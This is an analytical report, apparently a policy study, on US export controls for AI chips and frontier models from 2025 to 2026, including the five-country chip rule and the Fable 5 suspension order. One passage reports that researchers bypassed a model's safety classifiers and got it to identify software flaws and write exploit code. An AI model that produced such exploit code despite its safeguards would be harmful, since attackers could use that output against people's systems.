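Oracle and Nvidia lobbied hard against the rule. Oracle, which sells cloud computing, called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". It planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS expected to exceed the 7% limit. Nvidia stood to lose chip sales. Their main argument was that buyers facing American caps would turn to Chinese suppliers, and it could still be right despite their self-interest.

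Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former Trump official, praised the approach in the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic had an interest too, because it develops closed models and stood to gain from rules that protected their weights and slowed foreign rivals. A congressional committee on China also urged the Biden administration to go ahead with the approach.

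Malaysia probably had the most to lose. CSIS cites projections that the country's data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. This growth explains some of the American worry, because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of the capacity. Australia was in the first tier and had about 3 gigawatts planned, so it was likely to attract projects that Malaysia lost.

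### The case for keeping tiers

A rule that covers only known smuggling routes tends to shift smuggling elsewhere. After the United States restricted chip sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smugglers turned to South-East Asia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected that controls on Malaysia and Thailand would push smuggling to India, Latin America or other parts of Asia. A worldwide rule with a middle tier would at least have covered new routes before smugglers began using them.

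They also valued the leverage that the caps provided. G42 had cut its ties with Chinese firms to get chips, and a cap that a government could raise by agreement would have given others a reason to make similar changes. This leverage depended on buyers having no good alternative. CSIS cited a projection that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million better ones in the United States alone. China would presumably use most of its output at home.

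The best argument for tiers may be that they are easier to administer. Four departments can review a licence application, and they can in theory take a disagreement to the president. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that if every large sale to every country needed its own decision, the system could stall and block exports that nobody had meant to stop. Tiers would let officials approve the easy cases in bulk and spend their time on the rest.

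The two authors therefore advised the Trump administration in May 2025 to keep the tiers but change which countries were in them. They recommended adding the whole EU, Iceland, Israel and Switzerland to the favoured group and giving India a higher cap. They also recommended dropping the 7% limit, because the 25% limit and the security conditions already served the same purpose. They wanted stricter rules for small orders, with review starting at about 300 H100s a year instead of 1,700, since a network of shell companies could otherwise collect large numbers of chips without review.

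They also wanted the government to say openly that a country could move up, but advised against specifying the reforms required, so as to keep bargaining power. This would have improved on a closed list, because a middle-tier government would have known that it could negotiate. But it would not have known what it had to do, and two governments that made the same reforms might have received different answers. CSIS went further and called for clear "graduation requirements", with an intermediate tier for countries that had large investments at risk and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly.

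### The objections

Critics doubted that middle-tier countries would accept their status. CSIS thought few of them had been serious competitors in advanced AI, but distinguished telling a country it was unlikely to win from telling it that it was "not allowed to try". It expected the richer countries to cooperate at first while developing simpler chips of their own, or to build on open models from China. Brookings likewise predicted that Brazil, India, Israel and the UAE would invest in supply chains outside American jurisdiction.

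These forecasts describe a slow process, and the rule never operated long enough to test them. Building an AI chip industry is very expensive, and an approved company in the middle tier could still have bought many American chips. The argument is stronger for countries with money and large ambitions, such as India and the Gulf states, than for most of the 150 countries.

Brookings also objected that the approvals would favour a few large American companies, which already had the security staff and compliance systems that the guidelines required. Officials who worked closely with these companies might come to protect the companies' position. The percentage limits would push each company towards the biggest markets, because three countries at 7% each would use up 21 of the 25 percentage points available. Smaller countries could have met every condition and still found that no approved company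 had any allowance left.

CSIS worried about approval delays. Data centre owners borrow heavily and need customers quickly, so a Malaysian company waiting for national approval might have had to lease its building to an American company that already had universal approval. Delays like this can favour insiders even when the criteria are formally open to outsiders.

The objections apply more to the lists and quotas than to the security conditions. BIS could have kept the audits, guards and limits on data transfer while opening universal approval to any company outside the embargoed group. That would have reduced American leverage over governments and the American lead, and given officials more applications to check.

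### The decision not to enforce

CSIS had predicted that President Trump would probably keep and expand the rule. Instead, on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. One of its objections was that giving dozens of countries second-tier status would harm diplomatic relations with them. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the new requirements and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule's text was still in the regulations in July 2025. The announcement did not lift the older controls on China, the other embargoed states, the Gulf and Central Asia.

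## Bilateral deals and the five-country chip rule, May 2025 to December 2026

BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and promised a simpler replacement, but it did not formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months. In the meantime, the Trump administration bargained over chips with individual governments, as its predecessor had done with the UAE. It also drafted two rules that it did not issue.

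### Terms for the Gulf and for China

President Trump was in the Gulf the week of the announcement. The UAE agreed to tighten its protections against diversion and to invest in American data centres at least as large as the ones it built at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's cap, each country could have imported about 13,200 such chips over three years, although approved companies could have added many more.

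The administration described these terms only in outline, so another government could not tell what it would have to do to get the same result. The investment condition also had little to do with diversion. A poorer state might police smuggling as well as the UAE does, but it could hardly afford a matching data centre in Texas.

The most detailed conditions published in this period applied to China, an embargoed state. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China and Macau. Under the rule, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and the orders may not take up factory capacity that American customers need. The recipient must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised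 remote use. A Chinese buyer can meet the screening requirement itself, but the volume limit depends on American demand.

That January the president also put a 25% tariff on certain chips, defined by TPP and memory speed. One of the two TPP ranges runs only from 20,800 to 21,100. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the White House gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips the tariff would cover. Using a range that narrow is close to listing a product by name, much as using the 1967 cut-off date in the NPT was close to listing five states.

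### A general rule that never came out

On 26 February 2026, a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" appeared on the website of the White House office that reviews regulations. It would have required US government permission for nearly all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026).

The conditions were stricter for larger orders. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that orders of under 1,000 chips could qualify for an exemption if the chipmaker monitored the chips after export and the buyer ran software to stop them from being linked into large clusters. A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips might need its government to give assurances to Washington. American officials might inspect the sites of projects with close to 200,000 chips. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that for orders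 of 200,000 or more, the department had considered requiring the buyer's country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

As reported, the draft graded orders by size, so a Polish company and a German one would have faced the same steps for orders of the same size. Buyers could also have known in advance which step applied. The government assurances would still have left room for bargaining, and the investment condition would have favoured rich countries. But any government could have asked for the terms, an option the Gulf agreements did not give other countries. The Commerce Department linked the draft to those agreements in a statement quoted in 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. It praised its "historic Middle East agreements" and said that officials were discussing "formalizing that approach".

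The department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. An American official told Reuters that it "was always a draft and remains a draft", Freifeld reported.

Three days later the department invited consortia led by American industry to submit proposals for the American AI Exports Program, which grew out of a July 2025 executive order. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the programme as a way to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad, along with American security standards. A consortium could choose a foreign government as a customer, but governments could not apply for any status under the programme, and exporters still had to comply with the chip controls.

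### The Megaspeed case

BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It was therefore generally lawful for a Chinese company to rent advanced American chips in someone else's data centre, even where shipping the same chips to the company needed a licence.

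The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also left it unclear whether exporters still needed a licence, as they had since 2023, to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The uncertainty lasted a year, until BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the requirement had remained in force (CM Trade Law, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026).

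Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, became the best-known case. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that more than $7.5 billion of shipments went to Chinese firms through Megaspeed's regional subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

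Some of the suspicion concerns missing chips. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI, and found unused server racks without their processors. This suggests that the chips were never installed there, though it does not show where they went. Investigators in Singapore and the United States are still examining the company. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that American agencies gave little help to Singapore's investigation, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026).

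The case became a political problem for the Commerce Department in November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after the disclosure of his relationship with Megaspeed's former top executive, and the department issued its new rule four days later. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had repeatedly postponed listing Singapore and acted only once critics turned on his department. The delay suggests that Singapore's place on the list depended on politics in Washington as well as on the risk. The timing does not make the rule wrong, and American officials had been worried about South-East Asia for well over a year. *US Reportedly Mulling Over AI Chip Export Curbs On Malaysia And Thailand* (Kamel, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the department was already preparing a draft that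 would have restricted sales to those two countries.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

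### Five named destinations

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, meaning the government put it into force first and invited comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027.

One half of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. A Malaysian company therefore needs American permission to transfer its chips to another Malaysian company. No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the required reports reach BIS. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) says these reports are monthly and must identify the equipment, its computing capacity, the quantities and the parties involved.

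This exemption has a practical justification, since American authorities can question and punish a company based in the United States more easily than one based in Jakarta, and the reports give them a record of where its chips went. But an American headquarters is only a rough sign of low risk. Singapore's investigation into possible false declarations about servers also covers Super Micro, an American supplier. A Thai, German or Japanese operator in Thailand needs a licence even if its security is better than that of an exempt American competitor. The AI Diffusion Rule would have favoured companies from 18 partner countries over local ones, but the new exemption favours only American companies.

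The evidence for listing the five countries is thin. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the rule's summary and "an unacceptable risk" in its background section. These are different tests, because a higher-than-normal risk can still be acceptable. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) found no country-by-country account of the evidence in the rule. Queiroz likewise found that the rule identified no Brazilian company and described no diversion in Brazil. Some of the evidence may be secret, and the government has good reason not to publish all of it while criminal investigations are under way. It could still have told the five governments in general terms what they were doing badly.

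Brazil's listing is the hardest to explain. The other four countries are close to one another and to the routes that investigators were already examining. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém, in Ceará, and Souza's *Data center no Brasil* points to a data centre for ByteDance in the same state. If so, that is a rather weak reason to list the whole country, because exporters already needed a licence to supply ByteDance anywhere, and the other half of the new rule covers companies that rent ByteDance large amounts of computing power. The listing might still give officials some control over chips for uses that the other half exempts, such as recommendations on ByteDance's TikTok.

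The commerce secretary may add any country to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The summary describes no procedure for removing one. According to the summary, governments that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A listed government therefore knows that it should stop evasion, but not how much improvement would be enough for removal or who would certify it.

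Listing also affects companies that design chips. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and the rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer or its parent comes from a place that faces a licence requirement. A start-up in Singapore may therefore find it harder to have its chips made.

### A controlled use and a list of customers

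The other half of the rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to one that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 state. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a combined TPP of more than 12 million.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
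|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |
| Nvidia GB300 | about 60,000 | about 200 |

At the prices CSIS used in 2025, 760 H100s would cost about $19 million, a small purchase for a cloud company. They are also far too few to train a leading model quickly. Running for a year at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The threshold is low enough to cover Chinese companies that rent chips to run models as well as those that rent them for training, and BIS says it is concerned about both. With each new generation, it will take fewer chips to reach the threshold unless BIS raises it, as happened with the computer limits of the 1990s.

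Operators cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's work between buildings, because the rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider keeping their Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's. A Chinese company might still be able to rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators, since the threshold applies to what each data centre or linked group supplies.

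The control also applies after the sale. If a data centre operator in Johor buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a large share of them to Alibaba, it needs a licence for the change. Operators that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will review applications case by case. The rule does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat.

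BIS calls the control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, but Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable". Garekar reports that data centres could legally supply Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until the government acted. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions can understandably complain if officials now treat those earlier arrangements as violations.

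This half is much closer to a general criterion than the list of five destinations is. It describes what the government is worried about. The operator of a data centre in Kuala Lumpur or Warsaw can comply by checking who owns its customers and limiting what it rents to some of them. The test is the same whether or not the operator is American.

For customers, however, the control is still a country list. It covers a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for medical research but not an Indian or Emirati company that rents the same chips to build a cyberweapon, although other export controls might apply. Case-by-case review may allow the medical project, but the Chinese company cannot escape the control by improving its security or opening its work to inspection, because the test depends on where its parent is headquartered.

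There is a reasonable case for combining ownership checks with shipment licensing. Ownership checks do little when a buyer lies about its customers or never installs the chips, as may have happened in Indonesia. Licensing lets officials examine the buyer before the chips ship. But BIS could have addressed that risk with conditions any buyer could meet, such as regular counts of installed chips. Malaysian and Brazilian operators with no Chinese customers could then have shown this without waiting for the US government to change its view of their country.

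### What the rescission removed

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement. Exporters still need licences for the destinations BIS covered in 2023, including the Gulf states, and now also for the five new ones. Poland, Switzerland and India, all in the middle tier, are on neither list, so they are better off than under the caps they would have faced.

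The export classification for model weights, 4E091, has also been repealed. An operator in Bangkok may therefore need a licence for its chips, while no control written specifically for weights covers those of a closed model. This reverses the reasoning behind the 2025 rule, that someone who stole an advanced model's weights could do serious harm. The repeal ends the odd difference in treatment between closed and open weights, but the risk of theft remains.

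The destination half of the new rule also has nothing as specific as the 2025 security standards, which a company from one of the five countries could have used to check its own compliance.

Two parts of the old rule survive, according to Morrison Foerster. One is an exception for certain chip manufacturing. The other is the worldwide reach of a rule under which the United States claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Chips that a Taiwanese factory ships directly to São Paulo are therefore still subject to American licensing.

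### The responses of the five governments

Singapore and Malaysia had both acted before the rule came out. In April 2025 Singapore's customs service and trade ministry warned companies not to use the country to evade other countries' chip controls, according to WorldECR's *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns* (2025). Singapore also charged three men with fraud in a case linked to Nvidia chips, according to WorldECR (2025). In July Malaysia began to require a permit for the export or transit of high-performance American AI chips, acting faster than its neighbours, according to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*. On 13 November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether companies had re-exported imported chips.

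None of this kept either country off the list. American officials may have thought the enforcement too weak, and Megaspeed's business had grown large in both countries. But without stated criteria, Malaysia cannot tell whether its permit system was considered, and other governments have less reason to expect a reward for passing a similar law.

After the announcement, Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and American officials. They called the country a trusted business hub and said they did not condone companies that used it to break other countries' laws. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, had spoken to the American deputy secretary of state about how to "facilitate trusted access" to AI infrastructure. Singapore seems to hope to negotiate some kind of approved status, and it is better placed to do so than most countries because about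 6,000 American companies are there.

Thailand was more accommodating. Its vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government had prepared for the rule, did not want the country to become a transit point for chips bound for China, and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment.

The Brazilian government began by assessing the impact of the US chip restrictions, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The government is likely to buy chips itself, since its science ministry plans to spend about 1 billion reais on expanding the country's computing capacity for AI, which Queiroz says could require thousands of advanced processors. The new licence requirement makes no exception for public institutions, so Brazil may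 still have to wait for US approval after it has the money and has chosen a supplier. An American cloud company building in Brazil under the government's own tax incentives for data centres would not need that licence.

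## Partner countries and access to frontier AI models in 2026

A country that cannot buy advanced chips can still use an advanced model, because the developer runs the model and customers send it requests over the internet. The AI Diffusion Rule placed no new limits on this kind of access. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and the company shut both down worldwide.

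### How Anthropic chose its partners

In April 2026, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company did not release it to the public because attackers could use it too. The partners used the model to scan and repair their own code, and by June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

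On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose them by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many maintain software that other organisations depend on, and others supply power, water, health care or communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but Anthropic did not detail these in its announcement.

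*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes the recipients of Claude Mythos as governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Anthropic did not name the countries. The Financial Times, citing one unnamed person, listed 14: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes a description of them as "friendly to the U.S." Twelve of them had been in the first tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, and India and Switzerland in the middle tier. Anthropic also planned to admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

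The overlap with the first tier may exist simply because many large software companies are in rich countries allied with the US. But Anthropic had consulted the US government about the expansion, so politics may also have contributed.

Anthropic's test was general and based on a hazard, but many organisations could do little to meet it. An electricity company serving five million people would fall far short of the 100 million figure, however good its security. The test suits a scheme for protecting widely used software, and organisations without access still get some of the benefit. A bank in Lagos is safer once its database supplier has fixed the flaws that Mythos found, even if no Nigerian organisation has access. However, nobody will have used Mythos to check the code that the bank wrote itself.

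### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5, for a small number of Glasswing partners, had fewer safeguards. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees too, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

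The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government disclosed no specific threat that contradicted it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that other models with similar abilities faced no export controls (EFF). Officials still had some reason to worry, because a user who gets past one safeguard may get past others, and Anthropic had warned that Fable could cause serious damage without safeguards.

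Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain or use the models. Gizmodo noted that the letter did not mention cybersecurity. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that officials had China, Russia and other countries of concern in mind.

The regulation that Lutnick cited applies to military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. Read literally, the order barred British government testers who had helped check Fable's safeguards, but it did not bar American criminals.

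An order limited to the listed countries would have matched the stated danger more closely. Nationality was a poor test of who was using the model, because a Chinese or Russian agency could easily open an account through a company in Ohio as well as one in Canada. The risk of access through Canadian companies is still the best defence of the broader order.

The department's legal power to issue the order was also doubtful. Users receive a model's answers but not its weights, and BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. According to the Harvard essay, it is therefore a stretch to call ordinary use of a model a release of its technology. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's ability through distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week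 before the department withdrew it.

Anthropic's conduct seems to have mattered too. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist in response. When officials had concerns about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same month as the Fable controls, they made the company release it in stages. This difference might reflect the two companies' relations with Washington, or just that Fable was already public.

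### How the department lifted the order

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex to a letter, and for their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the listed organisations as American. German companies were therefore excluded, although a German engineer at a listed American company could use the model. The November chip rule later favoured American companies in a similar way.

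He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. According to DW, the company had also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

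The following table separates the grounds for each decision.

| Decision | Hazard | Nationality | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's expansion, 2 June | Damage from an attack on the organisation's software | No stated test, but the reported countries were friendly to the United States | Organisations had to meet security requirements |
| Order, 12 June | Bypass of Fable's safeguards; possible military-intelligence use | All foreign nationals barred | Officials thought Anthropic uncooperative |
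| Partial release, 26 June | New assessment of diversion risks | American organisations and their foreign staff | Anthropic's work with officials |
| Withdrawal, 30 June | Diversion risks after the new safeguards | No licence needed for any nationality | Anthropic's three undertakings |

Only Anthropic could do anything to end the restriction. There was no condition that a Japanese hospital, for example, or its government could meet to regain access to Fable. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating with American officials over its international partners' access to Mythos 5.

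Published criteria would have helped Anthropic as well. The Atlantic Council wants the department to state which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Its proposal would also require officials to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending public access to a model. Emergency orders under the proposal would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. Based on the published account, the Amazon report would probably have had trouble meeting the standard for a suspension.

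### What the G7 meant by "trusted partners"

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the order was in force. They discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use leading American models despite the ban. These partners might be countries or companies, according to diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Much of the discussion was with Lutnick on the sidelines of a dinner.

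French President Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that Macron hoped for progress within weeks. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the technology's potential should be available to all countries (The National, 2026).

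In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier models on financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also agreed on data sharing, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models, according to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. They did not announce a scheme or a definition. Common evaluations could eventually help governments write access rules based on hazard, but they would not settle which countries' organisations should qualify.

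American officials were already using the term in other ways. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June, developers could voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners" (A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*). Lutnick used the phrase for the approved organisations in his letter of 26 June.

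The executive order also required agencies to write a framework for this early access, which they finished by August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it and that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. Fortune (2026) reported that the list of partners and the thresholds for covered models were also secret. Officials have good reason to keep some cyberattack tests secret, since attackers could learn from them, but that does not explain why a government cannot know what security measures would make it a trusted partner.

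In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, said he wanted trusted partners to help shape the controls so that countries applied similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Under his proposal, countries outside the group would still have no say in the rules, like buyers facing the NSG's guidelines.

### Pax Silica and the assurance to India

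In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a formal group of AI partners, to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals and energy for AI and to reduce dependence on China. The founding signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington research institute. India signed on 20 February 2026. In June the European Commission, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined, and Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were about to sign. By August there were 25 signatories.

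A government joins Pax Silica by signing a declaration on strengthening supply chains and coordinating economic security policy. The European Commission described its commitment in general terms, as working with global partners on AI and supply chain security (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). A separate AI declaration, signed by nearly three dozen countries, commits them to favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). These commitments do little to test whether a country can keep a model away from attackers.

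Membership in Pax Silica did not guarantee access to models either. The June order did not exempt citizens of the other founding members. The EU joined on 25 June, while its citizens were still barred from Fable, and a week later it was still seeking access to Mythos.

Singapore's experience with chips was similar. It was one of ten countries, including India, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, that signed a declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology, as *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reported on 16 November. The Commerce Department issued its rule naming Singapore as a diversion risk the same day. The declaration set up five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026), so it did not legally conflict with the chip rule. Still, Washington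 was treating Singapore as both a partner in preventing diversion and a place where the risk of diversion was unacceptable.

India raised the danger of an AI "kill switch" with American officials during the June summit. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in its technology ministry, said afterwards that there was "an understanding" that the United States would not cut off access to technology it had already provided. "I think that was an assurance," he told Seth (2026) in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*.

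The promise covered future models only once the United States had provided access to them, so it did not oblige Washington to offer India any new model. It also fits poorly with Lutnick's letters. The day after Krishnan's remarks were published, Lutnick reserved the right to remove organisations from the Mythos list, and four days later he reserved the right to reimpose controls. India had sought a similar promise in its nuclear deal, when it obtained unusual assurances about fuel supplies. A buyer can stockpile fuel, but a customer that uses a model over the internet cannot keep using it after the developer turns it off.

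### Alternatives for states outside the group

On 17 June, as the G7 summit ended, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation and invited all countries to join. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, connects the invitation with China's offer of cheap or free models. An organisation open to every state avoids accusations of favouritism, and the proposal resembles China's call in the NSG for terms that apply to all applicants. But open membership would not by itself determine which models a country could use or who would control them. Countries can also download Chinese open-weight models without joining any organisation.

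Such models may appeal even to America's partners. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence research institute RUSI. RUSI expects restrictions on American models to push more countries towards open-weight and national ones, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and Sarvam in India. A national model is harder for Washington to switch off, although its developer may still depend on American chips.

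India's interest in domestic models is understandable despite its partnership with the United States. *Distillation Under TRUST* (Thakker, 2026), a proposal published by CSIS, suggests an arrangement for distilling American models with India, partly to compete with Chinese models in developing countries. This would give India more than permission to query American models. But the United States would first have to accept distillation as a form of cooperation, even though it worries about Chinese companies using the same technique to copy its models.

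The Atlantic Council warns that the Fable case could set the default for how later administrations restrict models. It makes no forecast for countries outside the partner group, but if the warning proves right, those countries would face the same sudden loss of access as partners did in June, probably with less chance to bargain.

Winter-Levy and the other two Carnegie authors expect tighter American restrictions and a world of AI "haves and have-nots" if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives. Allies might negotiate some access, particularly for government agencies. The authors advise other countries to control something that AI developers need, such as part of the chip supply chain, so that the United States would be reluctant to cut them off. This advice suits the Netherlands, which makes essential chipmaking machines, but is of little use to a country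 such as Nepal.

Exclusion would do less harm if cheaper models caught up. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. A country outside the partner group would then mainly face a delay. That delay could still matter a great deal to a hospital or power company, because attackers might get such a model before the people defending its software could use one.

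## Proposals for AI rules based on hazard and security, 2023 to 2026

The American decisions of 2025 and 2026 left most governments unsure what would qualify them for chips or models. Since 2023, researchers have been designing regimes with explicit criteria. Most designs start from how dangerous an AI system is and how well its holder controls it, and they largely avoid naming countries.

### Certifying a country's regulation

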